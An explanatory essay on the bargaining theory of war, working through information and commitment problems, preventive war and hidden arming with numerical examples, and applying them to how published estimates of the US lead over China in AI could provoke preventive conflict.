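# How revealing a growing AI lead can turn an information problem into a commitment problem

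## What are an information problem and a commitment problem?

Political scientists who study the causes of war often treat a war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, such as territory or influence over a region, and sometimes they fight over it even though they could divide it by agreement. The bargaining theory of war offers two main explanations. In an information problem, at least one side does not know how strong or determined the other is, and the other has reason to misrepresent this. In a commitment problem, both sides may be fully informed, and a deal exists that both would prefer to war, but one of them would later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop it from doing so.

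Facts can resolve an information problem, but they do much less to resolve a commitment problem, and a fact about the future can create the worry behind one. This matters for the AI competition between the United States and China because governments, companies and forecasters keep publishing estimates of who is ahead and how fast the gap is changing.

### The bargaining range

Governments know before they start a war that it will kill people and destroy property. Both sides would have done better to sign the eventual settlement on the first day. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) therefore argues that any explanation of war between rational states must show both that a state expected to gain from fighting and why it could not get the same gain by negotiating. Several familiar explanations fail this test. For instance, the lack of a world government means that nobody stops a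 state from attacking, but it doesn't explain why the state would choose to attack rather than make a deal.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War costs A an amount c<sub>A</sub> and B an amount c<sub>B</sub>, in the same units as the prize. On average, then, A gets p − c<sub>A</sub> from a war and B gets 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>.

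Now consider a peaceful division that gives A a share x and B the rest. A prefers it to war if x is greater than p − c<sub>A</sub>. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>, which is the same as x being less than p + c<sub>B</sub>. Both conditions hold whenever

p − c<sub>A</sub> < x < p + c<sub>B</sub>.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, the total cost of the war, unless the range is cut off at 0 or 1. Since war always costs something, the range is never empty. A change in relative power moves the range up or down, which changes how much each side gets, but does not eliminate it. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

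The result rests on three assumptions: that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize finely. The third looks the weakest, because some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, though he thought side payments or links to other issues would usually get round it. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) went further. The two states could hold a lottery for the throne, with A's odds set at p, and each would have the same chance of winning it as in a war, without having to fight. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Indivisibility is therefore a commitment problem, which leaves two explanations for war, information problems and commitment problems.

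### Why a state hides its strength

A bargaining range may not prevent war if a state does not know where the range lies. Suppose A makes B a single offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A does not know whether B is weak, with a 0.2 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.6 chance, and thinks the two equally likely. War is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to a weak B and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to a strong B, and either type will accept any offer that gives it at least as much as war would.

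| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong | A's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (safe) | B accepts, A keeps 0.5 | B accepts, A keeps 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 (risky) | B accepts, A keeps 0.9 | B fights, A expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.6 | ½ |

The risky offer gives A more on average, so A does best to accept an even chance of war, even though it knows that a war would waste 0.2 in total. Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off, because a more generous offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side that makes it. The difficulty arises because no single split falls in the bargaining range for both a weak B and a strong B. The divisions that both sides prefer to war give A between 0.7 and 0.9 if B is weak, and between 0.3 and 0.5 if B is strong.

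Ignorance does not always lead to war, though. If A thought B was more than two-thirds likely to be strong, A would do better on average with the safe offer and would make it.

If A learns B's true strength before making the offer, it offers 0.1 to a weak B and 0.5 to a strong B, and each accepts. This avoids war and raises A's average payoff from 0.6 to 0.7. The extra 0.1 is the expected loss from A's earlier gamble, which carried a one-half chance of a war that would have destroyed 0.2.

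B can't solve the problem by telling A that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same. If A believed the claim, a weak B's share would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. A therefore has no reason to let the claim change its offer. Fearon proved a more general version. If B loses nothing by making an announcement, and A does not pick its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change. He found the same thing in the diplomacy of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

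States also understate their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew what a decade of reform had done for its own army. Telling the Russians this might have won Japan the concessions it wanted. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have given them time to prepare, weakening an advantage that depended partly on secrecy.

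Actions can persuade where words do not, if they carry burdens or risks that a weaker or less determined state would not accept. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public threats that would hurt a leader politically at home if they were not carried out. Mobilization convinces a rival partly because it could start a war, so a state may have to risk war to show that it is willing to fight.

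Fearon himself doubted how much of history this explains. If leaders often held important military secrets, a rival who stood firm in a crisis should make them think they had overrated their own chances of winning. He knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way, although they often revise their views of a rival's determination. He suggested that many disagreements about power may arise because war is so complicated that analysts interpret the same facts differently. If he is right, publishing facts will prevent fewer wars than the worked example implies.

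### Promises that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem can arise with the same numbers even when neither state has a secret. Suppose both states know that B's chance of winning is 0.2 today and will be 0.6 in a few years. The two bargaining ranges are the same as before, but one now follows the other in time. B would settle for 0.1 today but will later be able to refuse anything below 0.5. B could promise to keep accepting 0.1 permanently, and A would gladly agree. But B will gain by breaking the promise once it is stronger, and no court or police force can make B keep it. A can foresee this, and more information about B's strength won't help because A already knows how strong B is and will be. Whether A prefers to fight now depends on how large the shift in power is compared with the costs of war.

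An attack made for this reason is a preventive war. In *Preventive War*, Levy defines it as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in power, and sums up its logic as "better now than later". The definition covers limited strikes as well as full-scale wars. Levy's examples include Israel's attacks on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007.

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Nobody thought Iraq would go on to invade the United States, but if Iraq had controlled much more of the world's oil, it could have driven a much harder bargain with the United States. In the model, the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly, and both would like to avoid the losses of war. The declining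 state can still distrust its rival without thinking badly of it, because the rival will have both the means and the incentive to ask for more once it is stronger.

Preemptive war differs from preventive war, although people often use the words interchangeably. A preemptive attacker thinks the other side is about to strike and wants to strike first. The standard example is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. This is also a commitment problem, but it doesn't require a long-term change in power. Let p<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and p<sub>s</sub> its chance if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least p<sub>f</sub> − c<sub>A</sub>, and B only if A's share is at most p<sub>s</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. No division satisfies both once p<sub>f</sub> − p<sub>s</sub> is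 greater than c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. With costs of 0.1 on each side, striking first rather than second would have to add more than 0.2 to A's chance of winning. Fearon doubted that an advantage this large often causes war by itself, and thought preventive motives were more common and more important. An AI lead mainly raises the preventive worry, because the other state fears what the leading state will be able to do later.

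Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, doubts that commitment problems explain much. Gartzke compares war to poker, where betting would be pointless if every player held the same cards in every round and everyone knew them. The argument about preventive war is similar. Almost every war ends in a settlement. If the two states could foresee that settlement, they could have signed it before fighting. If they could not, they were uncertain, and the commitment problem was really an information problem. If no settlement would hold, the war has to continue until one side can no longer fight, and that prospect should deter both states.

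The first step of this argument is doubtful, since a settlement may hold after a war only because of what the war did. For example, a state whose arms factories have been destroyed can keep a promise it would have broken if they were still running. Powell similarly describes the use of force as a way for a state to lock in a share while it still can. Gartzke's last point is harder to answer, and it is especially important between states with nuclear weapons.

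The 1930s give Powell's argument some support, because they show that two governments can move closer to war as they learn more about each other. Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. If uncertainty had been the only problem, learning more should have brought Britain closer to a deal. Instead, Britain grew steadily more confident that it was unwilling to satisfy Hitler, and it went to war. Powell grants that uncertainty persisted throughout the decade, so this is not a clean example of a commitment problem. Real crises usually involve both problems, and the two are most thoroughly mixed when a state can arm in secret.

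### Level, trajectory and intention

A disclosure about AI can cover the current size of a lead, its likely growth, or what its holder intends to do with it. These matter to different parts of the argument, but news reports and speeches tend to conflate them.

The level of the lead is its current size. Volz and Metz reported in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (September 2026) that Western experts generally put the leading American models around six months ahead of China's. In the model, a figure like this is evidence about p today, and publishing it addresses the information problem. The evidence is loose because there is no agreed way to convert a six-month lead in model quality into a probability of winning a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles,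 and they expect different parties to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. Washington and Beijing could disagree about how to read the evidence even if they had identical test results.

The lead's trajectory is how it is likely to change, and reports have disagreed about it. In mid-September, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Someone could accept that the lead was six months in September and still believe either that it will grow or that it will shrink. The trajectory determines which country is the declining state and therefore has the preventive motive. That country is China if the lead is growing and the United States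 if China is catching up.

Politicians often announce level and trajectory together. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that America is leading China and will continue to do so. If the Chinese government believed the first part, it would be easier for the two countries to agree on a bargain that fits their current strength, but the second part gives China a reason to doubt that the bargain would last.

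A rival may also be unsure of the leader's intentions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that a foreign government would have to believe three things before it took extreme action to stop American AI development. The first is that AI can give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. The second is that the United States is on track to gain that advantage, and the third is that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Doubt about any of these makes an attack less tempting, so evidence of good intentions can help even when the lead is large and growing.

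If the leading state would not want to exploit its advantage, but the lagging state does not know this, the danger is an information problem, and believable evidence would remove it. If the leading state would gain by going back on its word once it had the advantage, the danger is a commitment problem, and Patell and Guest argue that something has to change what that state could do or what it would gain by doing it. They add that intentions do not stay fixed, because governments change and the same leaders may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach. Even an administration that describes its own aims truthfully cannot speak for the one that holds the lead ten years later.

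## When does a power shift that both sides foresee lead to war?

A declining state attacks a rising rival when even the largest concession the rival can make today would not make up for the better terms it will demand later. Otherwise the two can avoid war, because fighting would harm the declining state too and the rival can give up a great deal now. A small model shows how large the shift in power must be before war breaks out.

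### A two-period example

Suppose the two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 in the next period, and value both equally. If they fight today, the winner takes both prizes. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The declining state proposes each division, and the rising state accepts if it gets at least as much as it would by fighting. Both know that the rising state's chance of winning is 0.2 today and will be 0.9 in the next period.

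If the declining state attacks today, it has a 0.8 chance of winning prizes worth 2. After subtracting the cost of war, its expected payoff is 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5.

In the second period, the rising state could fight and expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it will refuse any smaller share, leaving the declining state at most 0.2. Today, the declining state can at best keep the whole prize, which is worth 1. The rising state would agree to this because fighting today is worth only 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to it, while waiting is worth 0.8. The best possible peace therefore gives the declining state 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, and it attacks because war today is worth 1.5 to it.

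If the rising state's chance of winning will be only 0.4, it will settle for 0.3 in the second period. The declining state can then keep 1 in the first period and 0.7 in the second, for a total of 1.7 from peace.

| Rising state's chance of winning next period | Share it will insist on next period | Declining state's best total from peace | Declining state's total from war today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
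| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Indifferent |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | War |

Once the rising state's future chance of winning a war is above 0.4, each further increase of 0.1 lowers the most the declining state can get from peace by 0.1. War becomes the better choice for the declining state when that chance exceeds 0.6.

At 0.9, fighting leaves the declining state with 1.5 and the rising state with 0.3, a total of 1.8 out of a possible 2. If the rising state instead took only 0.4 in the second period, the declining state would get 1.6, and both would be better off than if they fought. The same is true of any share between 0.3 and 0.5. The rising state would gladly promise to take such a share, but nothing can hold it to that promise once it can get 0.8 by threatening to fight.

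The rising state will have more bargaining power later, but today it can offer only today's prize, which is 0.3 less than the declining state could get by fighting. If the rising state could borrow 0.3 from a third country and hand the money over now, there would be no war, and it would still come out ahead. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, describes this as a kind of liquidity constraint, which loans or foreign aid could ease.

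The same constraint appears in some models of coups. A government of the poor that wants to buy off a rich elite during an economic slump can cut the elite's taxes to zero, but no further. Any additional payment has to come later, when the economy has recovered and the elite can no longer threaten a coup. The elite expects the government not to pay then, so it launches the coup during the slump.

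### How large is large enough?

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found this mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and preventive wars, and gave a general condition for it. In that condition, T is the total value of everything the two sides have to divide, now and later. M<sub>R</sub> is what the rising state can secure by fighting, and M<sub>D</sub> is what the declining state can secure. The weight both sides put on the next period relative to this one is δ, which lies between 0 and 1.

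In the next period the rising state will never settle for less than it could win by force. So the most it can credibly leave to the declining state, counting everything it gives up today, is T − δM<sub>R</sub>(next). If the declining state can get more than this by fighting now, no peaceful agreement will hold. Rearranging that comparison gives

δM<sub>R</sub>(next) − M<sub>R</sub>(now) > T − [M<sub>R</sub>(now) + M<sub>D</sub>(now)].

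The left side is how much the rising state's power grows from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the total the two states save by not fighting. War is certain if the growth in power is larger than the surplus. In the example at 0.9, the rising state's power grows from 0.3 to 0.8, a gain of 0.5, and the surplus is 0.2. At 0.6, both sides of the condition equal 0.2.

The condition depends only on what each state can get by fighting, so it holds whichever state makes the offers. Smaller shifts can also cause war if the rising state has more bargaining power. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) uses a version of the model in which the rising state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two states save by avoiding a war in the second period. With the same numbers, the declining state would then attack if the rising state's future chance of winning were above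 0.4.

A two-period model also makes war look harder to provoke than it is in a long rivalry. The most the rising state can concede today is the whole of today's prize, which is half of everything at stake when there are two periods but much less when the contest has no end date. Powell considers a rivalry with no end date in which war costs each side a fixed share of the prize in every later period. If both states care enough about the future, war is certain once the rising state's chance of winning jumps in a single period by more than the two shares combined. With costs of 0.1 each and a starting chance of 0.2, a jump of slightly more than 0.2 is enough. If the states care only half as much about each period as about the one before it, the jump has to exceed 0.5. Patience therefore makes this kind of war more likely, although people usually expect it to help cooperation.

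The threshold rises with the cost of war relative to the prize. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds a trade barrier to the standard model, which the states can keep or remove in each period. The barrier doesn't slow the power shift, but it makes the states poorer by shrinking the resource they are dividing, which may weaken the declining state's motive to attack. In the two-period example, halving both prizes while leaving the cost of war unchanged would raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8.

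Preserving peace can also be expensive because it requires weapons. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles about deterring the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower seems to have thought that deterrence would work, but worried that paying for it indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". This motive for war could exist without any shift in power. When power is also shifting, the cost of arming reduces what the states save by keeping the peace, so a smaller shift is enough to cause war.

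### Can a slow shift cause war?

Powell's condition compares the surplus with the change in a single period, which is why political scientists often say that a shift has to be rapid as well as large. But few ordinary changes look fast enough. In the 2004 article, Powell cited his earlier judgment that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though he admitted that realistic numbers for such a simple model are very hard to find. He later added that a state in relative decline can often offset part of the change by spending more on its military.

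The best statistical support Powell could cite for the mechanism comes from American state governments. One way to lock in a policy is to give the governor a veto over individual spending items. A party has most reason to do this when it usually holds the governorship but controls the legislature only temporarily. The political scientist Rui de Figueiredo found evidence that parties behave this way. In a legislature, control can shift overnight when a few seats change hands. Powell acknowledged that where institutions are weak, it is much less clear what could shift power so quickly, and the same doubt applies to power shifts between countries.

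Krainin (2015) derived a different sufficient condition for preventive war and concluded from it that even relatively slow shifts in power can cause war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. This result connects bargaining models to power transition theory, an older school of thought that traces great-power wars to long-run differences in economic development.

A longer version of the example shows how slow growth can have this effect. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning is 0.2 today, rises by 0.05 a year for ten years, and then stays at 0.7. War costs each side a tenth of the prize in every later year. Both states value next year's prize at 99% of this year's, so the whole future is worth 100 times one year's prize. Each yearly increase of 0.05 is well below the jump of about 0.2 that would guarantee war on its own.

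If the declining state attacks today, it can expect (0.8 − 0.1) × 100 = 70. If the rising state instead offers it the entire prize for all ten years, those years are worth about 9.6. After that, the rising state will insist on 0.6 of the prize every year, and the remaining 0.4 is worth about 36.2 to the declining state today. The total is less than 46, so even receiving the entire prize for ten years would not make up for the declining state's permanent loss of bargaining power afterward.

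The result depends heavily on patience. If the states valued next year's prize at only 90% of this year's, the whole future would be worth 10, and to the declining state an attack would be worth 7 and the best peace about 7.8. A leader who expects to lose office in a few years may be similarly impatient. The calculation also assumes that both governments correctly foresee ten years of growth and that the rising state cannot limit its own strength during that time. Both assumptions are probably more likely to fail in a slow shift than in a sudden one, because there are more years in which a forecast can go wrong or a negotiation can succeed.

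A few years of peace after both governments notice a coming power shift are weak historical evidence that they have adjusted to it, because war may only be delayed. If the balance of power will hold steady for several years before it moves sharply, neither state gains by fighting early. They can divide what they dispute according to their current strength and remain at peace until the shift is close.

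### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux objects that all these calculations let the states negotiate over the prize but treat the growth in power as outside their control. If the growth will cause a war that hurts both states, the rising state has a good reason to give some of it up, for example by canceling a weapons program or pulling troops back from a border.

Chadefaux therefore adds a stock of military resources to the model. Each side's share determines its chance of winning in the next period. An offer now divides both the territory and these resources. Chadefaux proves that the two states never fight in this game, however large or fast the original shift would have been.

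The two-period example shows why. Suppose the rising state gives up enough military strength today that its chance of winning next period will be 0.5 instead of 0.9. It will then settle for 0.4, and the declining state can get up to 1.6 from peace, compared with 1.5 from war. Limiting the rising state's chance of winning to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves neither side worse off than war would. The payoffs are the same as under the promise of moderation that nobody believed, but the declining state no longer has to trust the rising state not to exploit its strength.

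Governments have made bargains like this. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of his country's navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had a stronger economy and had announced it would build a fleet "second to none". Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the two countries, along with Japan, France and Italy, limited their fleets. The agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

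Through the European Coal and Steel Community, founded by treaty in 1951, France and Germany placed two industries essential for war under a common authority that could monitor them and impose fines. This left Germany's economy free to grow. The authority could not physically stop a government from cheating, but it could give early warning, and the rules were so precise that a government that kept breaking them would reveal that it was doing so deliberately.

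These cases show that states can trade away military strength, but it is much harder to show that the trades prevented wars. Nobody can observe the naval race that would have followed without the Washington treaty. Chadefaux suspects that such bargains are more common than they look, because a state that expects its growth to alarm a rival may quietly limit that growth before any negotiation begins. That is plausible, but such restraint leaves little evidence, so the argument is difficult to test.

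The proof also assumes that a state can give up any amount of power. But a state either has a first nuclear weapon or does not, so there may be no intermediate level of strength that satisfies both sides. If the rising state gives up too little, its rival still attacks, and if it gives up too much, it becomes the declining state and has to worry about its rival's promises instead. Knowledge, training and experience are also hard to surrender. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such assets win wars only in combination with material ones, which a state can give up. That argument is weaker for a technology in which a great deal of knowledge and a small amount of equipment produce most of the strength.

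A more common difficulty is that the sources of military power are often valuable for other reasons. Chadefaux's basic model assumes that weapons bring no benefit except in war. But territory and economic growth bring both wealth and strength, and Chadefaux doubts that China, for example, would slow its economy just to reassure its neighbors. Fearon showed in 1996 that two states dividing a source of power can still avoid war by making gradual concessions. That result requires power to change smoothly as territory changes hands, which it may not do if the territory includes a mountain pass. It also requires both states to be equally patient. Chadefaux drops the second requirement and finds that war can return. A declining state that cares about the future will demand a large share today to protect its later position, and an impatient rising state may refuse to concede so much so soon. On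 this reasoning, the most dangerous pair might be a patient autocracy in decline and an impatient democracy on the rise, though Chadefaux concedes that nobody has a good way to measure how patient governments are.

Other countries also complicate the bargain, because a state that disarms to reassure one neighbor becomes weaker against all the others and may lose more to them than it saves by avoiding the war. In a simplified three-state version of the model, Chadefaux shows that this can make fighting the better choice even when power is negotiable. Domestic politics can also make a bargain harder to keep, since a later government may resume the program that its predecessor gave up. Many Japanese officers and right-wing politicians regarded the London Naval Agreement of 1930, a successor to the Washington treaty, as a betrayal, and Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had accepted it, was the target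 of an assassination attempt that year.

Even without these obstacles, the declining state must be able to check that its rival has given up the strength it agreed to surrender. In Chadefaux's model, both states always know how military resources are divided, but a rival that could hide a weapons program would have little reason to trade it away.

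## What happens when a state can arm without being seen?

A government that fears a hidden weapons program may attack without proof, and it will sometimes attack a rival that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro (2014) model this danger in *Known Unknowns*. The power shift in their model is endogenous, meaning it results from a state's decision to invest in military strength, which a threat of attack might deter. An exogenous shift, such as one caused by general economic growth, does not depend on a choice that a threat could deter.

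Most of the bargaining models described so far take the shift in power as given. Debs and Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts result from states' own decisions, which fits Powell's judgment that economic growth usually changes military power too slowly to cause a war. If they are right, a rival's decisions matter more than its growth rate, and a government can hide its decisions.

### The game

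The model has two players. The target is a state that could become stronger by arming, and the deterrer is the state that would lose from this. They divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The first period has three steps:

1. The target decides whether to invest in arms, which will not be ready until the second period.
2. If the target has invested, the deterrer detects this with probability s. Otherwise it sees nothing. It also sees nothing if the target has not invested, so a detection is proof of arming but silence is ambiguous.
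3. The deterrer either attacks, which destroys any program before the arms are ready, or offers the target a share of the prize.

In the second period, the two states bargain again based on their strength at that point. Without the delay in the first step, the deterrer would have no time to act.

Let w<sub>T</sub>(0) be what the target expects from fighting over one period's prize without new arms, w<sub>T</sub>(1) what it expects with them, and w<sub>D</sub>(0) what the deterrer expects from fighting an unarmed target. As before, δ is the weight both states put on the next period. The outcome depends on s and three other quantities:

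- k, the cost of investing
- E = δ[w<sub>T</sub>(1) − w<sub>T</sub>(0)], the extra share of the second prize that an armed target could insist on
- C = 1 − w<sub>T</sub>(0) − w<sub>D</sub>(0), the part of the prize that a preventive war would waste

Peace is certain if at least one of these conditions holds:

E ≤ C  or  (1 − s)E ≤ k.

Under the first condition, the arms would change too little to be worth a war, so the target may still arm and the deterrer tolerates it. Under the second, the deterrer is so likely to notice a program that starting one is a bad investment, because the target pays k for certain and gains E only if it escapes detection, which happens with probability 1 − s. War is possible only when both conditions fail.

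### Why neither side settles on one policy

Suppose both conditions fail. If the deterrer detects a program, it attacks, because E is greater than C. If it detects nothing, its best response depends on whether it expects the target to have armed. If the target never armed, the deterrer would have no reason to attack after detecting nothing, so the target could arm and probably avoid both detection and attack. If the target always armed, the deterrer would always attack, and the target would have wasted its money.

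In equilibrium, neither state can be sure what the other will do. The target arms with some probability q, and after silence the deterrer holds back with some probability r. These probabilities can describe how unsure each government is about a decision the other has already made, so leaders need not choose at random.

Each probability has to leave the other state indifferent between its two options. The target gains from arming only if the deterrer sees nothing and also holds back, so arming breaks even when (1 − s)rE = k. This gives

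r = k / [(1 − s)E].

After silence, an attack costs the deterrer C and saves it E if the target is in fact arming. It is therefore indifferent when it thinks the chance of this is C/E. By Bayes' rule, that chance is q(1 − s) / (1 − qs). Setting the two equal gives

q = 1 / [s + (1 − s)E/C].

Oddly, each state's behavior depends on the other's costs. If war becomes cheaper for the deterrer, the target arms less often. If arming becomes cheaper for the target, the deterrer attacks more often after silence.

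The probability of war is 1 − (1 − qs)r. Some of these wars are mistaken preventive wars, in which the deterrer attacks a target that was not arming. Their share of all wars is (1 − q)(1 − r) divided by the probability of war.

### A worked example

Suppose the target has a 0.2 chance of winning a war, as in the earlier examples, and war costs each side 0.1. The total cost of a preventive war, C, is then 0.2. Investing costs the target 0.1 and raises its chance of winning to 0.7, so E is 0.5 if both states value the two periods equally.

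Attacking gives the deterrer a payoff of 0.7 in the first period and 0.9 in the second, for a total of 1.6. Holding back gives it a total of 1.8 if the target is not arming and 1.3 if the target is. The two options have the same expected payoff when the deterrer thinks there is a 40% chance that the target is arming.

Now suppose the deterrer detects half of all programs. The formulas give q = 4/7 and r = 0.4. In 70 plays of the game, the target would arm 40 times on average, and the deterrer would catch it in 20 of them and attack. In the other 50 plays, the deterrer would see nothing but would attack anyway in 30, and in 18 of those 30 the target would not have armed. War would therefore occur in 50 of the 70 plays (71%), and 18 of those 50 wars (36%) would be mistaken.

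| Chance of detecting a program | Target arms | Deterrer holds back after silence | War | Share of wars that are mistaken | Target arms and gets away with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 60% | 8% |
| 50% | 57% | 40% | 71% | 36% | 11% |
| 70% | 69% | 67% | 66% | 16% | 14% |
| 79% | 76% | 95% | 62% | 2% | 15% |
| 80% or more | 0% | 100% | 0% | none | 0% |

Better detection makes the target arm more often, until the chance of detection reaches 80%. Finding nothing is more reassuring when the deterrer is good at spotting programs, so the deterrer becomes more willing to hold back. The target takes advantage of this by arming more often, until the chance that it is arming when nothing has been detected is back up to 40%.

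Most of the benefit of better detection comes at the 80% threshold. Raising detection from zero to 79% lowers the probability of war by 18 percentage points, and raising it to 80% removes the remaining 62. The deterrer's average payoff is 1.6 at every level of detection below 80%, because the extra programs that succeed cancel out the gain from having fewer wars. At 80% it rises to 1.8. A government that spent heavily to improve its detection from 50% to 79% would therefore get fewer mistaken wars but be no better off overall.

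The threshold is 1 − k/E, so it is higher when arms cost less or are more powerful. If investing cost 0.05 instead of 0.1, the deterrer would have to detect 90% of programs to be safe, and at a cost of 0.02 it would have to detect 96%. An investment that also has civilian uses costs the state less on balance, so it is also harder to deter.

### Why a choice to arm reverses the result

As the earlier two-period example showed, a large enough exogenous shift in power causes war even between fully informed states. If the target's chance of winning were going to rise from 0.2 to 0.7 whatever it did, the deterrer would attack, and better intelligence about the target would not prevent the attack.

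If the target has to choose to arm and the deterrer is certain to notice, the same numbers lead to peace. The target knows that investing would bring an attack before its arms were ready, and that it would have spent 0.1 for nothing. So it does not invest, and the deterrer has no reason to attack. Debs and Monteiro prove that this holds for an endogenous shift of any size. With s = 1, the left side of the second peace condition is zero, so the condition holds as long as arming costs anything.

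A large exogenous shift in power can lead to war because it gives the declining state a reason to attack. When the shift is endogenous, meaning that it depends on the rival's decision to arm, a large shift can instead help prevent war by making the declining state's threat to attack believable. If the rival knows that its program will be seen, that threat is enough to stop it from arming. War over an endogenous shift therefore requires poor information. The rival must think it might finish arming before anyone notices, and the declining state must doubt that it would notice in time.

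This result started an argument over whether the model describes an information problem or a commitment problem. On the blog Duck of Minerva in 2013, the political scientist David Lake objected that Debs and Monteiro had converted a commitment problem into an information problem. He thought the trouble between the United States and Iraq before the 2003 war was that Iraq could not make a binding promise not to develop weapons later. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) agreed that an inability to make such promises can cause war, but said it can do so only when states might also arm in secret, so there is no need to choose between the two explanations.

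In the model, there would be no war if the target could bind itself not to arm, even if the deterrer could detect nothing. Perfect detection would also prevent war, even if the target's promises were worthless. This is why information can do much more good here than it can when the shift in power is exogenous.

Proof that the target is not arming today does not show that the deterrer would detect arming next year. According to Debs and Monteiro, American officials in 2003 could neither rule out an existing Iraqi program nor be confident of catching a future one in time. A single inspection can address the first worry, but the second requires monitoring that the deterrer expects to last.

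### When a war disarms the target only for a while

The two-period game ends too soon for the target to try again after a war. Debs and Monteiro therefore also analyze a game with no end date, in which a preventive war stops the target from arming for N periods. After that, the target can start another program. Once it has armed, it stays armed permanently.

A war that disarms the target for longer is a better bargain for the deterrer, because it can spread the cost over more periods. Averaged in this way, the cost of war per period is

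C × (1 − δ) / (1 − δ<sup>N+1</sup>).

When information is poor, the deterrer does not attack if this average is at least δ[w<sub>T</sub>(1) − w<sub>T</sub>(0)]. If the average is smaller, war becomes possible.

In the longer game, the two states can also make a deal. The deterrer can give the target a larger share in every period and stop if it detects an arms program. This works only if the smallest increase the target would accept is less than the largest the deterrer would give. The threat of war helps by lowering the increase the target would accept, but if war is too attractive, the deterrer would rather fight than keep giving up the extra share.

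Suppose both states value the next period at 90% of the current one and the deterrer detects half of all programs. Investing has a one-time cost of 0.1 and raises the target's share by 0.1 in every later period, and a war costs 0.2 in total. As preventive war becomes more effective, the outcome changes twice.

| Periods a war keeps the target disarmed | Extra share per period the target needs in order not to arm | Most the deterrer would pay | Result |
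|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.084 | 0.081 | Target arms, deterrer does not attack |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.066 | Deterrer pays, peace without arming |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.038 | Deterrer pays, peace without arming |
| 6 | 0.037 | 0.035 | War likely, 85% of wars mistaken |
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.020 | War likely, 93% of wars mistaken |

When a war secures only one period of disarmament, the deterrer would not attack even if it caught the target arming, so the target demands large concessions and the deal narrowly fails. With two to five periods, the threat to attack is credible, but the losses from war are still large enough that the deterrer prefers to make concessions. From six periods on, it prefers to risk war.

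The most effective wars are also the most likely to be mistaken. If a war's effects last 20 periods, the target arms only 6% of the time when it has the opportunity, because it has so much to fear from an attack. The deterrer still attacks after 78% of silent periods, although the chance that the target is arming is then only about 3%. Attacking at such low odds can be rational because it lowers the deterrer's payoff by 0.2 once and removes the threat for a long time, while an armed target would lower that payoff by 0.1 in every later period. In general, Debs and Monteiro find that more effective preventive wars make war possible under more conditions. Where war is already possible, greater effectiveness makes it slightly less frequent but raises the share of wars that are mistaken.

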